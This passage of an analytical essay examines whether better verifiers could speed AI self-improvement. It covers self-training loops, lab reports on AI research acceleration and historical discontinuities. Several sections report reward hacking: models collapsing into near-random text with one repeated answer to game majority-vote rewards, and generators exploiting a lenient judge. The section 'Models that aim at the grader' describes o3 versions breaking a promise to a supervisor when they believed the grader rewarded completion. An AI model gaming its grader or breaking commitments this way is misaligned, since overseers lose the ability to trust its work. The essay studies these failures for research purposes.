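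The loop mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Over three rounds, the share of puzzles that Gemma 3 4B solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Gains were smaller when the model trained on a broad set of reasoning problems that included proofs and open scientific questions, at 1.6 points on competition mathematics and 2.9 on word problems with tables. Doubling the self-generated data from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of solutions slightly lowered two of the five test scores.

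### Agreement as the reward

Some loops have no judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. If 14 of the 32 solutions give the answer 12, and no other answer is as common, those 14 earn the reward even if 12 is wrong. The model updated after every 16 problems, so the answers it was rewarded for kept changing as it learned.

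On two of the three training sets, the loop matched training with true answers and roughly doubled the base model's accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. The reward jumped at the same moment because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, which produces perfect agreement. The same thing happened on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through the data.

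*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) explains part of this with a proof that training on majority votes pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer to a problem towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. The collapse goes further, because the model stops giving even its most likely answers and gives one answer to every problem instead. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that, after 846 steps of this training on science questions, could still do the reasoning but gave final answers that no longer depended on it. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and both answers earned the full reward.

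Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The first was to stop training at peak accuracy, which they could locate using known answers to 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174). The second was to take the labels from a frozen copy of the original model, which kept training stable at a similar accuracy. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. With this approach, the model improved through three passes without collapsing and did nearly as well as when trained with true answers on the full set. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in three other models, while a variant that also used rephrased questions stayed stable.

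Agreement therefore works best on problems that the model already tends to get right, but a capability jump would need it to work on the hardest problems.

### Why scattered errors do less harm

These loops also correct some answers that the majority had wrong, even though a majority vote on any single problem can only return the answer the model already favours. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by majority vote and tested it on 134 hard problems left out of training. The original model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, its most common answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would explain.

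Their explanation is that every update combines many problems and changes parameters that all of them share. In their measurements, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Whether wrong labels do harm depends on whether their effects add up. If each of B problems pushes the parameters by a typical amount s, the length of the combined push is:

length = s × √(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

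ρ is the average alignment between the pushes, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. With true labels, ρ was about 0.02 on problems where the majority answer was right. For the errors of majority voting, it was about as low as for random rewards. With 256 problems, the combined push is about 40s if ρ is 0.02 and 16s if ρ is 0; with 10,000 problems, it is about 1,400s and 100s. The correct signal therefore outweighs scattered errors by more as the batch grows.

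Wilson and colleagues then deliberately corrupted true labels. They compared the resulting updates with the correct one using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Reversing 30% of the labels at random left the expected direction unchanged. Reversing 20% by a rule based on solution length cut the cosine to 0.29. Reversing 31% by that rule cut it to −0.13, so the average update would have made the model slightly worse.

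This makes it harder to compare verifiers for training by their false acceptance rates. A verifier that makes many unrelated mistakes can train a generator better than one that makes fewer but always favours long answers. An existing learned reward model did fairly well on this test, with a cosine of 0.98. But the researchers measured it before any generator had trained against it, and such training moves a generator towards errors the verifier makes consistently.

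Training with true labels still gave better results than majority voting. On a standard test of 500 problems, the accuracy of a single attempt rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority voting and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority voting and to 84.5% with true labels. In majority voting, the most common answers become the labels for later training, so a loop that barely improves their accuracy soon has little to learn from. The run was short, and by its end the share of solutions with a readable final answer had fallen from 84% to 75%.

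### A model as its own judge

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used a frozen copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge solutions from the copy being trained. One task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers wrote four versions of the judge's instructions. With three of them, the model being trained eventually found wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its reward rose while its real performance suffered. With the most explicit version, it improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the answers.

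The researchers arrived at that version by reducing false acceptances, which they needed a program to count. The model alone gave the verdicts, but the design of the judge drew on outside information. For a task that no program can check, developers would have to find the right instructions some other way.

On simple integration problems, the generator improved even though the judge accepted about 10% of bad solutions and rejected about 10% of good ones. The judge's false acceptance rate rose slowly during training.

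In the most closed version, the model generated practice problems, solved them and judged the results. It reached 43% on the qualifying test of the MIT Integration Bee, which the researchers describe as an 8% improvement, and then stopped improving. They attribute the plateau to the frozen judge. The test has only 20 questions, so the gain is at most one or two more correct answers.

In a more successful pairing, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which itself scored 42% on the test, judged a stronger generator that started at 50%. The generator reached 67% and was still improving when the researchers stopped to save money. Here too, the judge's own skill did not strictly limit the generator. Checking an integral is much easier than finding one, because differentiating the answer should give back the original function.

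### What optimisation does to an imperfect verifier

A verifier's score reflects both real quality and the verifier's error, so picking the highest-scoring work selects for both. Light selection mostly yields better work, but as real improvements become harder to find, a growing share of each gain in score comes from error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. The researchers then selected answers using the imitations and checked them against the original. For picking the best of n answers, the true score followed this curve:

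true gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β describes how quickly the imitation's errors offset that improvement. The true gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The curve for reinforcement learning also rises and then falls, but its formula has the logarithm of d in place of the second d.

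Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls to 0.75 when d is 3 and to zero when d is 4, although the verifier's own score keeps rising. A better verifier with half the β would double the peak gain to 2, but the peak would move to d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers to reach by selection alone. On this curve, a better verifier raises the limit smoothly, but much of the extra gain requires many more answers.

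Recent loops have also improved and then declined. The agreement loop on DAPO appeared to succeed for hundreds of steps before failing, and so did training against the mathematics verifier that a single character could fool. A short experiment would have missed both failures.

Chen and colleagues describe a study by Lin in which models trained repeatedly on programming tasks and a program checked the results. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to nearly zero. Two standard methods of keeping a model close to its earlier versions did not prevent the collapse. Some collapses therefore come from the training process itself, and even a perfect verifier would not prevent them.

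### Models that aim at the grader

Reward hacking can begin by accident, when a model writes something that the verifier wrongly accepts. A model that has learned what graders are could search for such outputs deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims at the grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims at the intended task, as long as the grader rewards the task.

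The team from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. These described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
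3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
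|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or the company's leadership, although the strength of the trend varied. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

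To check the method, the team built models that deliberately served the grader, users or the company's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three each model served. The main result, however, comes from only one series of models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, but the effect did not appear. Both results may be right, because the models and their training differ, but reward-seeking doesn't seem to follow automatically from RLVR.

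Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were hard to exploit, increasingly so as training went on.

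Theorists are trying to explain when such behaviour spreads. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking, and suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start.

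Training on varied tasks can favor learning what the grader rewards over learning habits specific to one task. If training covers 100 equally common kinds of task, for example, a habit that helps with only one kind can earn a reward in at most 1% of attempts, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. A learned verifier that worked in many fields would give developers this kind of varied training. The more fields it covered, the more it might encourage generators to look for its mistakes.

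### A ranking of verifiers

Chen and colleagues put the sources of verdicts in order of reliability.

| Rank | Source of verdicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers | They cover few tasks |
| 2 | Running the work, for example with tests or benchmarks | Work can pass and still be wrong |
| 3 | Learned judges and reward models | Their own competence limits them, and generators can exploit them |
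| 4 | A model's confidence or agreement with itself | These are the easiest signals to exploit |

Across the surveyed papers, systems with more reliable verifiers improved themselves more. The survey describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Like other evidence from easily checked domains, it is only a correlation.

Agreement is in the lowest rank, yet in experiments, models trained on it improved at mathematics about as fast for several hundred steps as models trained on true answers. The ranking may therefore be a better predictor of how long a loop keeps improving than of how fast it improves at first.

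Even a little outside information can matter. In the Mirror Loop study, which the survey describes, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. After a single outside check in the third round, they began adding new content again. Chen and colleagues conclude that fully closed loops degrade, but that practical systems don't have to be fully closed. Nobody has established how little outside information is enough to prevent the degradation.

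### Retraining the verifier along with the generator

A natural response to these failures is to improve the verifier too. If the generator's outputs exploit a weakness in the verifier, the next version can learn to reject them.

The logic puzzles offer a direct test, since the same model played both roles and both changed in every round. After one round, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy as a verifier rose from 55% to 72% on a balanced sample of 100 solutions, and its false acceptance rate fell from 42% to 18%. In the Lean experiment, training a model to solve problems didn't change its judgement of proofs, so the benefit to the verifier seems to depend on the task or the method. Despite the verifier's large improvement on the puzzles, the next round added only 2.6 points, and the verifier was still rejecting 19 of the 50 correct solutions in the sample.

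Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether labels should change during training. Shafayat and colleagues got more stable training from a frozen model's labels. Wilson and colleagues found that such labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced updates with much less of the correct signal. Each choice has a drawback that could explain the difference. A frozen model repeats the same mistakes on every pass, so their effects can build up. Fresh labels vary more, but the generator can change them by changing its own answers, which is how the agreement loop collapsed.

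Retraining has worked better where something outside the loop corrected the verifier. DeepSeekMath-V2 used mathematicians' scores for this, and the contest in which one player plants errors and a critic looks for them used known answers. Without outside correction, a generator and verifier that share parameters also tend to share mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that rewards based on a model's confidence give too much credit to the errors the model is most sure of, and retraining on those verdicts would make the errors harder to remove. They consider it an open question whether a self-trained verifier escapes this circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

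How much outside information a loop needs depends on what the information is for. About 174 known answers were enough to show when to stop training on DAPO, but they didn't raise the peak. True labels raised the level the loop had reached on the logic puzzles, but this required a correct answer for every training puzzle.

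## Observations from AI laboratories: research with and without an automatic score

AI companies now use their own models for research every day, with people setting the goals and approving the results. This work tests the argument's first premise, that checking is the binding limit, more realistically than logic puzzles do. If the premise holds, models should do much better on research tasks with an automatic score than on those without one, and people should spend more and more of their time checking.

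### Tasks with an automatic score

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, describes a test the company runs on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so real training runs wouldn't speed up 52-fold. The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same task.

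Code that people have already optimised is much harder to improve. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Their 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4% each. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that a 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and contributors said that most of the time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a record set in March 2026, and the models made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people would have gained about 4% for the same money.

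In the speedrun, timing a training run shows whether an idea worked, so slow or unreliable checking can't explain this result. The models ran short of good ideas to test. Newer models seem to do better. METR (2026) considers Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, and cites its strong performance on a version called the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun as a main reason. Timing a run was just as easy before, so the gain must have come from a better generator. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

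Agents can also do well when the score is fixed but the method is open. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, recovering 23% of the gap would mean scoring 64.6, and recovering 97% would mean scoring 79.4. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

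The comparison favours the agents in working time, since two people working normal hours for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An automatic score can therefore be accurate for a small experiment but a poor guide to whether the method will work at production scale.

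*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) extended this kind of work to ten problems. Agents at Anthropic tried to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Researchers already knew how to measure these failures. The result doesn't show that agents could find an unknown failure or decide which of the ten matters most.

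OpenAI's figures fit the premise less easily. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from data OpenAI published in November that agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A program can usually test inference code for speed and correct output, so these failures suggest that agents need more than easy checking to succeed.

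### Choosing the next step

To study research judgement, Anthropic examined records of real work sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments where a researcher's choice had sent the work on a detour. It gave several Claude models the session up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could also see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

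Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the person could have done better, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. In another 127 moments, where the person's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of one and 20% of the other would win 42% overall.

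The second set of moments is also some evidence that the judge doesn't automatically favour Claude's suggestions. But nobody carried out those suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. Seeing the end of the session helped it, much as a reference solution would. A verifier that had to choose between steps during the research wouldn't have this help. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of nearly nine points, so the 13-point rise is only moderately strong evidence of improvement.

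A Claude model also judged whether the coding sessions in the essay were successful, meaning that the agent clearly completed the user's task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If the judge was equally lenient throughout, it could have overstated the success rate, but its leniency would not explain the increase. The increase could still be misleading if newer models became better at appearing successful, or if people began to delegate different kinds of work.

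AI systems have done less well on work that people judge. In TASTE, the best model matched experts' preferences between research proposals only 60% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's capability tests of public models, to which METR added tasks that require judgement. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This is a pass-or-fail measure, so it could miss steady improvement below the pass mark.

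In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task tests models directly as verifiers, in a field where no program can decide which arguments are good. The same update found that some other capabilities were still improving exponentially.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts,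 and had trouble picking out the key findings.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. In a closed loop, a verifier with this bias could reject the better examples and train the generator on the generator's own weaker ones. People outside the loop would have to notice the mistake, as Epoch's graders did. The bias may also help explain why the models kept their first attempts, since a model that overrates its draft is less likely to revise it.

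### Tests that accept poor code

Code is one of the easiest kinds of work to check automatically, but in METR's study of 18 repository tasks, working code often wasn't ready to use. In a March 2026 note, METR similarly concluded that many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests aren't good enough to merge into the projects the tasks come from.

Benchmark scores can also be too high because models have seen the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark whose tasks developers had screened by hand, had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) gives two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. The score can therefore be too high or too low. Anthropic's essay cites the rise in SWE-bench scores,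 from low single digits to near the maximum in two years, as evidence of progress, but some of that rise may reflect familiarity with the problems.

The difference between work with and without an automatic score is partly one of degree. If developers reward a model only for passing tests, training does not encourage it to write code that people can maintain. A learned verifier that scored readability could improve training even in programming, where checking already seems easy.

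Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all of them agree. This is evidence that an ability can improve quickly even when there is no simple test for it, but it rests on impressions. The amount of code is easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of quality. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

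Scores on well-defined tasks may also exaggerate how reliably agents do everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The measure was the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

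The gap is so large partly because 80% is a demanding standard for everyday requests. If one request in five were impossible as stated, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. A low 80% figure is also compatible with OpenAI's agents finishing nearly half of much longer tasks. But an agent needs to be reliable to build on its own results without a person checking each one.

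### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to measure how much faster the company's research is moving as a whole, which tests of single tasks can't show. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

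The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
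| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's later acceleration would look larger than it was.

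At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a year of progress would put Anthropic's models about 0.9 years ahead of the old trend. That is a clear rate change, but much smaller than the leaps of more than ten years that AI Impacts found to be rare. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who considered only public models could argue for a single step up with Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. The acceleration becomes visible when internal models are included, so people outside the company could mistake a rate change for a level jump.

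METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speedup, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If this share applied to the full 0.9 years, AI would account for about 0.7 years. The public can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report.

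Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it didn't want confidential information to help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material. The redacted evidence may be stronger than the published benchmarks, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so it may not settle the question even for those who have seen it.

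METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that AI research is held back by the lack of a better verifier, because the finding applies mainly to well-specified tasks, where checking is already easy and a shortage of good checking would hardly show up. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how METR assessed research judgement or human review.

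### Where people have become the bottleneck

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. It explains this with Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall speed. If review takes 20% of the time needed for a code change, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the whole change takes 28% of the original time. That makes it about 3.6 times as fast, and review, though no slower than before, now takes up 71% of the remaining time.

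Anthropic has responded with a learned verifier, a Claude model that checks each proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a substantial gain, because the engineers who wrote the code had missed these bugs, but the verifier would still have passed about two-thirds of them. The figure doesn't cover false alarms, which would add to the work of the people the reviewer is meant to relieve.

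The bottleneck extends beyond code. Anthropic's employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. A verifier that could reliably pick the best proposals would be valuable here, since neither timing code nor running tests shows which project deserves the effort. OpenAI likewise reports that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

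Better selection of experiments would not remove other limits on research. Most experiments need compute, and a lab can't run every promising one at once. Cotra estimates that, with such limits, AI could have to make research labour about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. A better verifier could save some compute by rejecting weak experiments early, but the strong ones would still take time to run.

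These reports support a weaker version of the first premise. Checking has become an important limit on how quickly companies can use what their models produce, though not the only one. The limit isn't absolute, since the acceleration at Anthropic took place while human review was a bottleneck.

### One curve or two

Anthropic expects AI systems' judgement to improve along with their other capabilities. It says that every capability it can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Research taste might be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. On this reading, ordinary progress will let AI systems do work that is hard to check, without a breakthrough in verification.

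The philosopher Toby Ord instead thinks that tasks without easy checks follow a lower curve. Anthropic's claim does little to rule this out, because the abilities that are hardest to check are also the hardest to measure. Anthropic gives two examples from work that is harder to check, but one relies on a Claude model as the judge and the other on staff impressions. The results from METR and Epoch, where people judged the work, fit Ord's view better.

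Broader measurements are consistent with both readings. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that tasks that are harder to verify may not have seen the same speedup. WeirdML V2, where models write machine-learning code without outside tools, did not show the same acceleration. A program scores that test too, so the reason can't be that the work is hard to check. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused recent reinforcement learning on this kind of set-up, though there is also too little early data to detect a change reliably. Part of the difference between the two supposed curves may therefore come from what companies choose to train on, which they could change without a new kind of verifier.

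A lower curve for judgement could reflect a delay or a slower rate of improvement, and the two imply different jumps. If judgement trails checkable skills by a steady 18 months, a verifier that made it as easy to train as those skills would produce about 18 months of progress at first, whenever it arrived. If judgement improves at half the speed, the gap grows by six months every year, so a later verifier would produce a larger gain. The 13-point rise in the next-step study shows that measured judgement is improving, but two models and a Claude judge aren't enough to distinguish a delay from a slower rate. Distinguishing them would require testing several generations of models on the same tasks, with the results judged by people or checked against later events.

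## The historical record: what followed when checking became cheap

In some fields, results have always been easy to check reliably. In others, developers began training on such checks at a roughly known date. Progress in these fields is evidence about the argument's last premise, that a good verifier would bring a sudden change. We compare progress by calendar time because a Go rating and the length of a software task have no other common unit.

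### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

The researchers applied this to 38 trends, from ship sizes to chess programs, and found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of them. Those 20 trends had 88 such jumps in total, but only 20 of the jumps stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Ten events caused clear jumps of more than a century.

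| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload | 351 |
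| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. Even this rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI cases had a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won the 2012 competition, although there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

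Easier checking doesn't seem to have caused any of the ten discontinuities. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) connects some of them with new physics, unusual investment and, in three cases, a threshold. A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years before one could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, and the first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liners. The same happened with missiles, and Grace thinks that anyone watching rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

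This is the closest historical parallel to a verifier that releases unused ability. It requires a large ability that has been growing unnoticed and a single obstacle that disappears all at once.

The record temperature for superconductors jumped in the 1980s because physicists found a new family of materials to test, not because checking became easier. They had been able to test whether a cooled material superconducts since 1911. The record rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it, and Grace interprets the jump as the start of this faster rate.

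### Games

A program can determine the winner of a finished Go game without error by applying the rules. Go programmers have always had this perfect verifier, yet their programs stayed below professional level until 2015. Progress then depended on neural networks, search methods and computing power.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in 2017, learned from the rules alone, without human games. Its network looks at a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of who will win, v. A search that explores 1,600 continuations then produces better move probabilities, π. The system plays itself to the end of the game, the rules give the result z (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and training reduces:

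loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large parameters

The first term trains a learned verifier to evaluate unfinished positions, and the second trains the generator to choose the moves that the search selected. This creates a closed loop in which the rules correct the learned verifier after every game.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After 36 hours of training, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after three days it won 100 games out of 100 against that version. The learning curve rose steeply and then flattened. A longer run of 40 days and 29 million games produced the final version. The ratings below use Elo, a scale calculated from game results.

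| Version | Elo rating | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,144 | |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 3,739 | 595 |
| AlphaGo Master (early 2017) | 4,858 | 1,119 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 5,185 | 327 |

AlphaGo Zero went from random to superhuman play in days of training, but its improvement over the best existing program was the smallest of the three. A closed loop can therefore improve very quickly during training while adding little to the state of the art, which is what forecasts of a capability jump are about.

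The case for a jump is stronger for generality, because AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero used one method for Go, chess and shogi. AI Impacts mentions the claim that this was a discontinuity but did not investigate it, and doubts whether anyone had been working to improve generality before.

### Training on checkable answers since 2024

RLVR comes closer to the situation in the argument. Final answers in mathematics were easy to check long before 2024, but that year developers began to use such checks heavily in training. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

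To see whether progress had changed, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later models. On three measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well.

AI Impacts' method gives a rough estimate of the level jump. Epoch's capabilities index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130. According to Epoch AI, non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year. At that rate, scores would have risen 1.4 points in the next twelve weeks, but o1-mini scored 136.6 at the end of that period. This put it 5.3 points ahead of the trend, or about 0.9 years of progress. The index's 90% interval for o1-mini gives a range of 0.3 to 1.1 years. By the same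 calculation, the full o1 model, released in December, was about 1.6 years ahead.

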